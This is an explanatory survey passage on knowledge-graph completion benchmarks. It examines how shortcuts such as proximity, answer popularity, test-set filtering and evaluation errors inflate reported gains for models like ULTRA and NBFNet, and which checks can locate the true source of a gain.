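ULTRA's graph of relations records only which pairs of relations meet at an entity. In *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?*, Huang, Barceló and colleagues (2025) constructed a task that requires more information. Its simplest version has three "positive" relations and three "negative" ones. Within each set, any two relations meet at some entity, but only the positive set has an entity where all three meet. A system has to predict links to groups of entities joined by positive relations and not to groups joined by negative ones. The two sets look identical in ULTRA's graph, and ULTRA's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. MOTIF, which can also record larger patterns, scored 100% when these included three relations meeting at one entity.

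The benefit on real data is much smaller. The table shows how the average zero-shot MRR over 51 graphs varies with the patterns that the graph of relations records. The last three rows come from *Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* (2026), which extends ULTRA to a system called Ultra+.

| System | Patterns recorded | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | None | 0.082 |
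| MOTIF | Head-to-tail pairs only | 0.361 |
| ULTRA | All four types of pair | 0.374 |
| MOTIF | Paths of up to three facts | 0.378 |
| Ultra+ | Paths of two facts | 0.375 |
| Ultra+ | The same, with open and closed paths separated | 0.384 |
| Ultra+ | Paths of up to three facts, open and closed separated | 0.387 |

MOTIF fails almost completely without any patterns, so these networks need information about how relations connect. They don't necessarily use it to follow rules, because the same information can also help a network identify candidates of the right type for the query.

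In the rows for Ultra+, a closed path of two facts is a pair of relations that link the same two entities. Recording these pairs separately raised the MRR by 0.009, and adding paths of three facts raised it by another 0.003. Most of the improvement therefore came from the kind of information in a one-step rule, such as "if X is Y's friend, Y is X's friend".

Transfer also works less well when the subject matter changes. *KGPFN* (2026), a system trained on the same three graphs as ULTRA, has an overall MRR of 0.396 without further training and 0.434 after training on each target dataset. The extra training helped greatly on several graphs about very different subjects. MRR rose from 0.116 to 0.291 on ConceptNet100k, a graph of common-sense knowledge, and from 0.276 to 0.405 on Hetionet, a biomedical graph.

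### Ranking candidates by distance

Shomer and colleagues tested whether a system could do well on inductive benchmarks while ignoring relations altogether. They used personalised PageRank, a formula that requires no training. Imagine a walker who starts at the query entity and follows links at random in either direction. At each step, the walker has a fixed chance, α, of jumping back to the start. A candidate's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

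score(v) = α × [P₀(v) + (1 − α)P₁(v) + (1 − α)²P₂(v) + …]

Here Pₖ(v) is the probability that a random walk of k steps from the query entity ends at v. If α is 0.15, the formula weights two-step walks by 0.85² ≈ 0.72 and five-step walks by 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44, before applying the factor α outside the brackets. Candidates with many short routes from the query entity therefore score highest. Since the formula ignores relations, each candidate has the same score for bornIn(ana, ?) as for marriedTo(ana, ?).

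The table shows Hits@10, in percent, for PageRank and the best trained model on some of the datasets. FB-50 is a dataset from FB15k-237 in which some relations are new.

| Dataset | PageRank | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| WN18RR v1 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| WN18RR v3 | 45.2 | 56.8 |
| FB15k-237 v1 | 41.2 | 60.7 |
| FB15k-237 v4 | 38.4 | 66.8 |
| FB-50 | 20.5 | 21.8 |
| ILPC, large | 22.5 | 14.6 |
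| Full WN18RR | 46.2 | 59.9 |
| Full FB15k-237 | 2.7 | 66.6 |

Across the inductive datasets, the best trained models scored on average between a quarter and a third higher than PageRank. The gap is small on most of the WordNet datasets but large on FB15k-237 v1 to v4. PageRank's win on the large ILPC dataset is less impressive because the competitor was NodePiece, a baseline that Galkin, Berrendorf and Hoyt had supplied for others to beat.

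Shomer and colleagues attribute PageRank's success to right answers being closer to the query entity than wrong ones. For each test query, they measured the shortest path from the query entity to the right answer and to the wrong ones. Over 25 datasets, the difference between the two averages had a correlation of 0.87 with PageRank's Hits@10. Cutting up a graph increases this difference. Right answers usually have several short paths to the query entity, so some remain after the cut, while wrong answers have fewer, and losing one often leaves only a much longer path. Across the datasets from FB15k-237 that include new relations, right answers are on average 2.42 steps closer than wrong ones, compared with 0.46 steps in the full graph.

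Adjusting the procedure doesn't solve the problem. Shomer and colleagues generated 51 more datasets from FB15k-237, using 17 settings. PageRank's average Hits@10 was at least 16.6% for every setting and lowest when the training graph was very small.

Distance may not be the only reason PageRank does so badly on the full FB15k-237. PageRank tends to rank direct neighbours of the query entity near the top, and these are never right because the benchmark filters out test facts that join linked entities. The smaller datasets have no such filter. Shomer and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were direct neighbours of the query entity in FB15k-237 v4, so some test facts there must join linked entities. This also supports the likely explanation for why Anil and colleagues got better results on these datasets with remove-one-hop turned off.

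### Scores on the rebuilt datasets

To reduce the shortcut, Shomer and colleagues built new datasets with algorithms that divide a graph into dense parts with few links between them. This destroys fewer of the routes within each part. The table gives the average Hits@10 (in percent) on the old and new datasets. NeuralLP learns weighted rules, and InGram is an early network for new relations.

| System | WN18RR, old | WN18RR, new | FB15k-237 with new relations, old | FB15k-237 with new relations, new |
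|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 66.0 | 45.1 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| NBFNet | 72.2 | 52.5 | 24.8 | 26.9 |
| RED-GNN | 70.6 | 50.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| NeuralLP | 67.6 | 26.4 | 16.2 | 20.0 |
| InGram | 49.9 | 23.0 | 29.6 | 22.0 |

Shomer and colleagues conclude that removing the shortcut greatly reduces performance. The WordNet results fit this conclusion, but the Freebase results don't fit it well. On Freebase, PageRank's score halved, while NBFNet and RED-GNN improved slightly, so these two networks probably didn't depend much on distance. The old and new datasets also contain different facts and may differ in difficulty for other reasons. A more direct test would keep the same queries and change only the distances.

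A method can still score well on the new WordNet datasets by using proximity. On one of the two target graphs, PageRank has a Hits@10 of 66.2%, compared with 75.5% for NBFNet. The procedure makes an inductive dataset resemble the graph it came from, and PageRank already does well on the full WN18RR.

The new datasets from Hetionet provide better evidence of transfer. PageRank scores only 3.2% and 2.2% on the two target graphs, while NBFNet scores 72.8% and 77.2%. ULTRA scores 69.1% and 86.3% without training on any part of Hetionet. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) reports higher scores, 86.1% and 90.8%, but cautions that the number of wrong candidates may vary between methods. Distance can't explain these results, but the popularity of certain answers might, and Shomer and colleagues did not test a popularity baseline on Hetionet.

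### Does it help to count an entity's links?

Popular entities have an advantage in any test built from randomly chosen facts. An entity with 100 facts is 100 times as likely to appear in such a test fact as an entity with one fact, but the wrong candidates usually come from a list in which each entity appears once.

Aiyappa and colleagues measured this degree bias on 90 graphs with only one kind of link. They tested how well 26 methods could tell real links from random unconnected pairs of nodes. Each method's score was the probability that it rates a real link above a random pair, so guessing gives 0.5. A method that only multiplies the two nodes' link counts scored 0.83 on average and ranked 13th.

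They also derived how well this method should do. Suppose the logarithm of the number of links per node follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a random pair of nodes, the logarithm of the product of their link counts then has mean 2μ and variance 2σ². For a real link, the variance is the same but the mean is higher by 2σ², because nodes with many links appear in more real links. The probability that the real link scores higher than the random pair is therefore Φ(σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A σ of 1 gives 0.84, and a σ of 2 gives 0.98.

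When Aiyappa and colleagues matched the unconnected pairs to the connected ones by how many links their nodes had, the link-counting method's score fell to 0.54 and it ranked last. The graph convolutional network, a standard graph neural network, rose from 14th place to second. A test that rewards counting links can therefore hide which methods have learned more than link counts.

Counting links is much less useful when a system has to rank every entity in a knowledge graph. Shomer and colleagues found that ranking candidates by their total number of links gave a Hits@10 of 6.0% on FB15k-237 and between 16% and 23% on its four smaller inductive datasets. Counting only facts with the relation in the query works better, because a country may have thousands of links but is never the right answer to a query about someone's profession.

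### Why common answers become even more common

Meilicke and colleagues showed that cutting a graph in two can make the most common answers to a query much more dominant. In the full FB15k-237, "actor" is the answer in 20.7% of the facts about people's professions, and no other profession reaches 10%. The table compares this with the four target graphs. The last column gives the MRR a system would get on profession queries by ranking professions only by how common they are.

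| Graph | Most common profession | Its share of profession facts | MRR from frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FB15k-237 | Actor | 20.7% | 0.432 |
| v1 | Singer-songwriter | 38.4% | 0.583 |
| v2 | Musician | 35.0% | 0.482 |
| v3 | Actor | 66.2% | 0.848 |
| v4 | Film producer | 36.9% | 0.669 |

This happens because professions are entities too, and an entity can belong to only one of the two graphs. If "actor" goes into the training graph, the target graph loses every fact that lists someone's profession as actor. The target graph keeps only the professions assigned to it, and a few of these account for most of its profession facts.

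### A baseline that uses one fact at a time

To test how well such frequencies can predict links, Meilicke and colleagues ran AnyBURL directly on each target graph and limited it to four simple patterns. The example rules and their confidence values come from FB15k-237 v3.

- **No condition:** everyone is an actor (66.2%).
- **The person has some other relation:** anyone who has made a film is a film director (33.3%).
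- **The person is linked to a particular entity:** anyone who has won a certain visual-effects award is a makeup artist (26.3%).
- **Two entities already share a fact:** if Y is X's friend, X is Y's friend (66.6%).

The baseline counts only the most confident rule, so each score depends on at most one fact about the query entity. It ran in less than six minutes per dataset on an office laptop. Its purpose is to test the benchmarks, and Meilicke and colleagues don't recommend it as a practical method.

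They compared it with published results on 27 datasets, including ILPC and the ones by Teru and colleagues. The table shows the average MRR for each group, calculated from their figures.

| Datasets | Baseline | ULTRA, zero-shot | ULTRA, fine-tuned | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR (4) | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.640 |
| FB15k-237 (4) | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.508 | 0.477 |
| NELL-995 (4) | 0.637 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.464 |
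| ILPC (2) | 0.286 | 0.296 | 0.306 | 0.100 |
| With new relations (13) | 0.329 | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.210 |
| All (27) | 0.429 | 0.435 | 0.443 | 0.342 |

Across all 27 datasets, the baseline averages only 0.006 behind zero-shot ULTRA. The gap is this small because of the four NELL-995 datasets, where the baseline leads by 0.060. Shomer and colleagues left NELL-995 out of their study because earlier work had found most of its facts too generic or meaningless. On the other 23 datasets, ULTRA averages 0.411 and the baseline 0.393. ULTRA is ahead on 17 of the 27 datasets, including 10 of the 13 with new relations. It therefore seems to have a real advantage on most of these graphs, but the advantage is small for a network that can combine several facts at once.

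The baseline also beat the best earlier model on 23 datasets, though some of those models were weak. The best earlier model on ILPC was again NodePiece, and on the Freebase and Wikidata datasets with new relations it was InGram, which did worse than NBFNet on most of Shomer and colleagues' new datasets. On FB15k-237 v1 to v4, where the earlier models were stronger, the baseline won by only 0.006 to 0.014, which is practically a tie. Even a tie weakens the claim that relational knowledge transfers, because the baseline learned nothing from the training graph.

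The four exceptions are the WN18RR datasets, where the best earlier models lead the baseline by 0.072 to 0.095 and also beat both versions of ULTRA. Part of this lead may come from differences in test sets. When Anil and colleagues ran NBFNet under a single protocol, it beat the baseline's published scores by only 0.011 to 0.056. Still, networks that train on WordNet's relations seem to learn something that the four patterns don't capture. They may be learning longer rules, but PageRank's success suggests that distance helps on these datasets, and elimination may also help, as it does on the full WN18RR.

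Researchers still rely on these benchmarks. *To Learn is to Wander* (October 2026) tests a new model on the same 54 graphs as ULTRA's other successors and takes those models' scores from their own papers.

### Does the baseline rule out transfer?

Two systems can have similar MRRs for different reasons. For example, one might rank the right answer first for half the queries and the other for the remaining half. Meilicke and colleagues suggest that ULTRA and the baseline may both use the skewed frequencies, and call this perhaps the simplest explanation, but they don't compare the two systems query by query. They conclude only that the existing results are not sufficient evidence that relational knowledge transfers.

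Even if ULTRA does rely on frequencies, it has transferred a useful general skill. Meilicke and colleagues programmed their baseline to count, whereas ULTRA must have learned from its three training graphs how to find common answers in a new one. Teru and colleagues argued that a different kind of transfer was possible, in which a model learns a rule about spouses in one graph and applies it in another.

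The baseline also includes some logical rules. Its fourth pattern covers statements such as "if Y is X's friend, X is Y's friend". These rules are especially useful on WordNet, where reversing known facts answers many queries. A network that only matches the baseline on a WordNet dataset may therefore have learned some simple rules. Meilicke and colleagues don't report separate scores for each pattern. Running the baseline without the fourth pattern would show how much of its success comes from popularity and how much from one-step rules.

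Popularity can also be legitimate knowledge, such as the dollar being the usual currency of film budgets. Ranking professions by frequency alone gives an MRR of 0.432 on the full FB15k-237. The increase to 0.848 on v3 comes mostly from how that dataset was made, so it can't be counted on elsewhere.

A more realistic test would leave the common entities in place. Meilicke and colleagues point out that a new product usually belongs to an existing category, and a new protein may interact with known ones. Researchers could add new people to a graph that still contains all the professions. The share of each profession would then stay close to its value in the full graph, and predicting from frequency alone would be less successful.

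### Two versions of AnyBURL

Anil and colleagues also ran AnyBURL on the datasets by Teru and colleagues, but their version used only general rules from the training graph, so it depended entirely on relational knowledge that transfers. The table compares the MRR of the two versions on the Freebase datasets and adds Anil and colleagues' result for NBFNet.

| System | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
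| AnyBURL, chains of facts from the training graph | 0.355 | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.318 |
| AnyBURL, four patterns from the target graph | 0.467 | 0.516 | 0.490 | 0.474 |
| NBFNet | 0.454 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.447 |

The comparison is fair only if the two studies tested their systems in the same way. Both ranked every entity in the target graph and scored each answer mainly by its most confident rule. Anil and colleagues used only the target graph's test facts, whereas some earlier studies also included the validation facts. Meilicke and colleagues don't specify which held-out facts they used. But the best earlier scores they list for these four datasets are all within 0.02 of Anil and colleagues' results for NBFNet, so the test sets were probably about equally difficult. A difference of that size could not explain a gap of 0.112 on v1 or 0.156 on v4.

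The version that learned from the target graph also did better on all eight datasets from WN18RR and NELL-995, although published scores for those datasets differ more between studies. So on these benchmarks, simple statistics from the target graph are more useful than the chains of facts that AnyBURL learned from the training graph in ten seconds.

This offers another explanation for NBFNet's lead over Anil and colleagues' version of AnyBURL. NBFNet passes messages over the target graph when it answers a query. A common profession receives messages from many people, so the network may detect how common it is. AnyBURL's transferred rules don't contain this information. Some of NBFNet's lead could therefore come from frequencies, even if it hasn't learned better rules.

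Giving AnyBURL both sets of rules would be a simple test of what transfers. If the chains from the training graph raised its MRR on v1 well above 0.467, they would be adding relational knowledge missing from the target graph's one-step statistics. If the score hardly changed, the dataset would be a poor test of whether any system, neural or symbolic, can transfer such rules.

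## How far should a benchmark gain be trusted, and how can it be checked?

Betz and colleagues estimate that about half of the path-based networks' lead over rules comes from two negative patterns. On WN18RR, the networks give low scores to words that already have a hypernym, and on FB15k-237, to candidates already linked to the query entity. The estimate is reasonable, but it depends on how we measure a pattern's contribution. For FB15k-237, the same experiments support estimates from about a quarter of the lead to all of it.

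### How much of the lead do the two patterns explain?

The figure of one half is the share of NBFNet's lead that closes when the rule system is given each pattern. On WN18RR, NBFNet led the logistic regression over AnyBURL's rules by 0.047 MRR (0.551 against 0.504). Adding the feature that records an existing hypernym raised the regression's MRR to 0.525, closing 0.021 of the lead, or 45%. On FB15k-237, NBFNet led by 0.056 (0.416 against 0.360), and deleting linked candidates from the rules' rankings closed 0.025 of that, also 45%.

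Betz and colleagues call this approach conservative because the feature and the filter contain only the pattern, so nothing else can have caused the improvement. This is true for the rule system, but we want to know how much the pattern contributes to the network's score, and the same pattern can help one system more than another.

On FB15k-237, we can also keep the network from using the pattern. Training NBFNet with remove-one-hop off lowered its MRR from 0.416 to 0.371, a drop equal to 80% of its lead. Hardly any of this drop can come from other effects of the setting, because deleting the linked candidates afterwards brought the MRR back to 0.415.

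The two shares differ because the filter adds 0.025 to the rules' MRR but 0.044 to the MRR of NBFNet trained without the setting. Part of the difference may come from how reciprocal ranks work. If two linked candidates rank above the right answer, deleting them raises its reciprocal rank from 0.33 to 1 when it is third, but only from 0.10 to 0.125 when it is tenth. The filter therefore helps most when a system ranks few other wrong candidates near the top. NBFNet may also rank more linked candidates near the top when the setting is off, since it then treats a direct link as evidence for an answer.

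The gap between the unfiltered rules (0.360) and the filtered network (0.415) has three parts. Replacing the rules with the network, without the filter, adds 0.011. Applying the filter to the rules adds 0.025. The remaining 0.019 appears only when the network and the filter are combined. If we measure the pattern's effect by giving it to the rules, this 0.019 counts as part of the network's contribution, but if we measure it by taking the pattern from the network, the 0.019 counts as part of the pattern's. The 45% is therefore the share of the gap that the rules would close if they could use the pattern, and the 80% is the share of its lead that the network would lose without it.

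The share also depends on the measure of accuracy. The table repeats the calculation for FB15k-237 with Hits@1 and Hits@10.

| Measure | Rules | NBFNet | Share of lead closed by filtering the rules' rankings | Share of lead lost with remove-one-hop off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits@1 | 0.275 | 0.324 | 59% | 108% |
| MRR | 0.360 | 0.416 | 45% | 80% |
| Hits@10 | 0.533 | 0.596 | 24% | 37% |

With the setting off, NBFNet ranks the right answer first slightly less often than the rules do (27.1% of queries against 27.5%), but it still gets more right answers into the top ten. The pattern mostly affects the order at the top. Most of NBFNet's lead on Hits@10 must come from some other way of bringing right answers near the top.

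Betz and colleagues did not remove the pattern from the network on WN18RR, where no training setting switches it off. Their perturbation test is not a substitute, because giving the right answer a second hypernym turns the pattern against that answer instead of removing its effect. The test lowered NBFNet's MRR on hypernym head queries to 0.088, below the rules' 0.129, but this drop doesn't show that the pattern explains more than NBFNet's whole lead over the rules. A proper test would need a network that cannot detect whether a candidate has a hypernym but keeps all its other information. This would be hard to build, because the same hypernym facts also provide positive evidence.

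The choice of rule system also matters. Many published comparisons use AnyBURL's standard method, so the next table starts from it and adds one improvement at a time.

| System | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL, standard method | 0.331 | 0.497 |
| With logistic regression | 0.360 | 0.504 |
| With the negative pattern as well | 0.385 | 0.525 |
| With all other existence features | – | 0.534 |
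| NBFNet | 0.416 | 0.551 |

About a third of the lead over the standard method remains on each benchmark (0.031 of 0.085 on FB15k-237 and 0.017 of 0.054 on WN18RR). The rows come from separate experiments, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. Better positive rules or further negative patterns could account for some of the remainder. Betz and colleagues studied only one pattern in detail on each benchmark, and they consider it plausible that the networks learned others involving several relations or steps.

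### Why is there no lead on YAGO3-10?

If the networks had learned generally better rules, we would expect them to lead on other large benchmarks too, but on YAGO3-10 NBFNet only performs as well as the rules. That benchmark lacks the filter that makes a direct link evidence against a candidate answer. Elimination should also help little with most of its queries, because about 60% of the test facts link people to teams they play for or are affiliated with, and a player can have several teams.

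YAGO3-10 probably leaves room for one model to outperform another, even though one simple rule about duplicate relations answers half the queries. In *Recipe-Controlled Decoder Audit for Structural Knowledge-Graph Completion*, Shan and Luo (2026) trained the embedding model ComplEx and obtained an MRR of 0.697, compared with the 0.563 they list for NBFNet.

The older ComplEx result in their comparison was 0.587, so the same model gained 0.110 from a different training procedure. Shan and Luo attribute 0.040 of this to comparing each right answer with every entity instead of 50 random ones, and another 0.060 to the optimiser, which adjusts the model's numbers during training. But the 0.060 is partly just the gain that the other changes did not explain. We should not rely on the exact difference between NBFNet and ComplEx until both have been trained with equal care and scored with the same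 code. Even so, a ceiling on the possible score probably does not explain why NBFNet matches the rules.

### When a gain had a different source

Researchers in this field have several times credited a new design with a gain that came from something else. The simplest cases were errors in evaluation. In *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) investigated why some neural models did very well on one benchmark and badly on another. For example, ConvKB's MRR was 22% higher than that of the older model ConvE on FB15k-237 but 42% lower on WN18RR. The table shows how results on FB15k-237 changed when they placed the right answer at random among candidates with the same score and removed a leak of test data.

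| Model | Published MRR | MRR after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 |
| TuckER | 0.358 | 0.353 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.243 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.150 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 |

ConvKB and CapsE benefited from ties because their original evaluations ranked the right answer ahead of every wrong candidate with the same score. On average, ConvKB gave 125 wrong candidates exactly the same score as the right answer, and CapsE gave 197. In one example, 8,520 of 14,541 candidates tied with the right answer. The ties arose because both networks replace negative numbers with zero, which zeroed about nine tenths of their internal values and left different candidates with the same score.

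KBAT, a message-passing network, had a different problem. Test facts had leaked into the procedure that generates its corrupted facts. Once Sun and colleagues fixed the leak, KBAT scored 0.157 no matter how they treated ties.

Other gains were real but had little to do with the component researchers had credited. Li, Shomer and colleagues (2022), in *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?*, replaced message passing in R-GCN, CompGCN and KBAT with a plain network, which transforms each entity's vector without information from its neighbours. Accuracy stayed about the same on every dataset. The best plain network had an MRR of 0.355 on FB15k-237 and 0.473 on WN18RR, compared with 0.355 and 0.472 for CompGCN. The message-passing models also did about as well when they used a randomly generated graph.

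The number of corrupted facts in training made a much larger difference. CompGCN's MRR on WN18RR fell from 0.472 to 0.329 when Li and colleagues trained it with 10 corrupted facts per true fact instead of using every entity to create them. R-GCN normally uses 10, and its MRR on FB15k-237 rose from 0.296 to 0.334 when they used every entity. Part of CompGCN's advantage over R-GCN therefore came from its training rather than its message passing.

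These results do not apply to NBFNet or A\*Net, which Li and colleagues did not test. Unlike R-GCN and CompGCN, these networks store no entity vectors, so without message passing they would give every candidate except the query entity the same score.

Shan and Luo also examined the scoring function, which they call the decoder. They kept the training procedure fixed and compared ComplEx with DistMult, a simpler decoder that cannot distinguish head from tail. ComplEx led by only 0.005 to 0.012 on five standard benchmarks, but by 0.143 on the small Kinship graph. On UMLS, another small graph, ComplEx led by 0.022 in one set of runs, but DistMult had led by 0.036 in an earlier set. Such small graphs are a poor basis for a general claim about which design is better.

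In their tests, removing label smoothing lowered one model's MRR on WN18RR by 0.041, nearly as much as NBFNet's lead of 0.047 over the rules. Label smoothing is a training technique that discourages a model from being completely certain. On FB15k-237, a network that first encodes entities and then scores links with a ComplEx decoder reached an MRR of 0.420, about the same as NBFNet's published 0.415. The training procedures differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it weakens the case that high scores on that benchmark come from following paths from the query entity.

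On WN18RR, NBFNet stayed well ahead of Shan and Luo's best model, 0.551 to 0.493. Shan and Luo suggest that passing messages along paths may have a real advantage on chains of hypernyms. Elimination could also explain part of the lead, and comparing overall scores cannot show how much of it comes from each.

### Temporal graphs

The same problem occurs in research on temporal knowledge graphs, where each fact has a date. Pan, Nayyeri and colleagues (2023), in *Do Temporal Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Learn or Memorize Shortcuts?*, found leaked test answers in two widely used datasets of political events. A naive rule-based model matched the best published results on both without deep learning.

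A related task is to forecast future facts from past ones. In *History Repeats Itself*, Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024) built a baseline that predicts earlier facts will recur. Against 11 other methods, it ranked first or third on three of five datasets. *Towards Better Evolution Modeling for Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an even simpler method, which counts how often items occur together and ignores dates. It scored about 23% below the best trained models on average, and 15% below them on GDELT, a large dataset of news events.

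Recurrence can be a legitimate basis for prediction, since two governments that met last month may well meet again. But if a model only matches a recurrence baseline, its score is not evidence that it learned how events develop.

### Do current evaluation practices catch these problems?

Later papers can repeat a wrong figure even after it has been corrected. *When Metrics Disagree* (Gul and Bhat, 2026) collects published results for 20 models on five benchmarks. It cites Sun and colleagues' correction, but its table still lists ConvKB with an MRR of 0.396 on FB15k-237, the highest of the 20. With the corrected score of 0.243, ConvKB would rank seventeenth.

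Gul and Bhat's main concern is that accuracy measures disagree. Averaged over the five benchmarks, ComplEx ranked first by MRR but sixth by mean rank, which is the average position of the right answers. DualE, another embedding model, ranked first by mean rank and seventh by MRR. They tried seven formulas for combining the measures, then tested whether a combined ranking from four benchmarks could predict the models' order on the fifth. The best formula had an average correlation of 0.53 with the actual order and picked the best model only a quarter of the time. A lead on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will do best on another.

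Moon and colleagues replace the reciprocal rank 1/r with a rescaled version of 1/rᵅ, in which a lower α puts less emphasis on the top ranks. Among six models on WN18RR, the embedding model HousE came last at α = 1, where the measure closely matches the MRR, and first at α = −1. The measure can also give more weight to facts about less popular entities and relations. On FB15k-237, TuckER led with equal weights, but pLogicNet, which learns logical rules, overtook it when those facts counted heavily.

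Neither study includes NBFNet or A\*Net when it compares entity rankings. The Hits@1 and Hits@10 figures for FB15k-237 suggest that the size of those networks' lead, and the explanation for it, would also change with how heavily the metric weights the top ranks.

No formula can make up for true facts that are missing from the data. Moon and colleagues trained ComplEx on YAGO3-10 and asked it which places are in Quebec. The test answer, the town of Rosemère, ranked 146th. Removing the 137 recorded correct answers above it moved it up to ninth. Seven of the eight places still above it were also in Quebec, although the dataset did not record this, so its true rank was second. Its reciprocal rank should have been 0.50 instead of 0.11. Such errors affect every system, but they most heavily penalise systems that are good at finding unrecorded facts, which is the purpose of link prediction.

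### What each check can establish

Several kinds of check can help to find the source of a gain, and each leaves something open.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Break the score down by relation and by head or tail query | Where the lead is largest, such as head queries for hypernym | Why the network does better there |
| Train on a small synthetic graph with a known pattern | Whether a network can learn the pattern under given settings | Whether it uses the pattern on a real graph, where other evidence is available |
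| Add or delete one fact and measure the scores again | Whether a trained network's scores depend on that kind of fact | How much of the benchmark score comes from it |
| Give the suspected pattern to the baseline | How much the pattern is worth to the baseline on that test set | How much it is worth to the network, or whether the network uses it |
| Remove a component or setting and retrain | How much the score depends on it under that training procedure | Which regularity it helped the network to use |
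| Run a baseline that ignores relations, such as PageRank | How high a score is possible without relational rules | Whether a network with a similar score works in the same way |
| Rebuild the split so that a shortcut is weaker | Whether the lead survives on the new data | Which difference between the splits changed the result |

The case for elimination on WN18RR is strong because several checks support it. The breakdown located the gap, the synthetic zoo graph suggested a cause, the perturbation test confirmed that the trained networks respond to it, and the added feature showed that the information is useful on this test set. Both of the last two checks were needed, because the perturbation test alone could have exposed a behavior that hardly affects the score, while the added feature alone could have improved the rules with information that the networks never used.

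Another advantage of synthetic graphs is that researchers know how the facts arose. In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts*, Özdemir, Gastinger and colleagues (2026) use them to evaluate forecasting models when the process that generates the facts changes over time. It is much harder to know when such a change happened in a real temporal graph.

Suppose a new network has an MRR of 0.43 on FB15k-237. We can start with checks that need no further training, by placing tied answers at random and deleting linked candidates from the rankings of every system compared. If the network's lead over a rule system shrinks, part of that lead came from the benchmark's filter. We can then compare the systems separately on each relation and direction, and on common and rare answers. Repeating the training with different random starting values shows whether the remaining lead is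 larger than the usual variation, which was about 0.002 for Shan and Luo's models on this benchmark. Perturbation tests and retraining to find out what the network has learned are worth doing only after these checks.

### If the network is more accurate, does the reason matter?

A benchmark score is a good estimate of accuracy on a real graph if the facts missing from that graph resemble the benchmark's test facts. In that case, someone who only wants good predictions can reasonably ignore whether the network uses rules, elimination or popularity. If the missing facts are different, knowing which of these the network uses helps to predict which gains will remain. For each regularity, we can ask whether it would still hold when the model completes a real graph.

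| Regularity | Would it hold when completing a real graph? |
|---|---|
| The right answer has no link to the query entity (FB15k-237) | No. The benchmark's builders created this pattern by filtering the test set. |
| A few answers dominate because the graph was split (inductive benchmarks) | No. A real graph keeps its other common answers. |
| Right answers are closer to the query entity than wrong ones | Usually, but by less than in the small inductive graphs. |
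| A word has only one hypernym (WN18RR) | Mostly, but it helps only if many words still lack one. |
| One answer is very common, such as the dollar for film budgets | Yes, if the new facts come from the same kind of source. |
| One relation nearly duplicates another (YAGO3-10) | Yes, but it helps only where one of the two facts is missing. |

A simple calculation shows how much the filter on FB15k-237 could matter. NBFNet leads the rules by 0.056 on test facts whose entities have no direct link in the training graph. Suppose it trails them by 0.20 on facts whose entities do have one, because it gives linked candidates low scores. (The 0.20 is invented, since nobody in this comparison measured it.) If a share s of the missing facts joins linked entities, NBFNet's overall lead is

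0.056 × (1 − s) − 0.20 × s

This reaches zero when s is about 22%. In the original FB15k test set, where many facts reversed training facts, the share was 80.9%. A user whose graph has a substantial share of such facts might do better with the rules, or with NBFNet trained with remove-one-hop off, even though both score lower on the benchmark.

Elimination could be more useful in other graphs than it is in WordNet. Suppose a graph of historical figures lists a birthplace for only half of them. For the query bornIn(?, porto), a system can safely rule out everyone with a recorded birthplace in another city, because people have only one birthplace. A network that has learned to eliminate candidates would have an advantage on this graph over rules without negation.

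Even a regularity that holds in the real graph may not be enough to complete it. *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) argues that the usual ranking test suits question answering but can be misleading for graph completion, where the aim is to add facts with high precision. Many real queries have no right answer, because the person never married or the film won no award, but the ranking still puts some candidate first.

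To measure how well a system rejects such candidates, researchers need known false statements as well as true ones. In *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2020) built such a test, YAGO3-TC, from a part of YAGO3-10 that they made nearly complete. According to Gul and Bhat's summary, simple methods that consider only entity types could do as well on it as more complex embedding models. Running NBFNet and a rule system on the same test would show whether the network's better rankings also make it better at deciding which facts to add.
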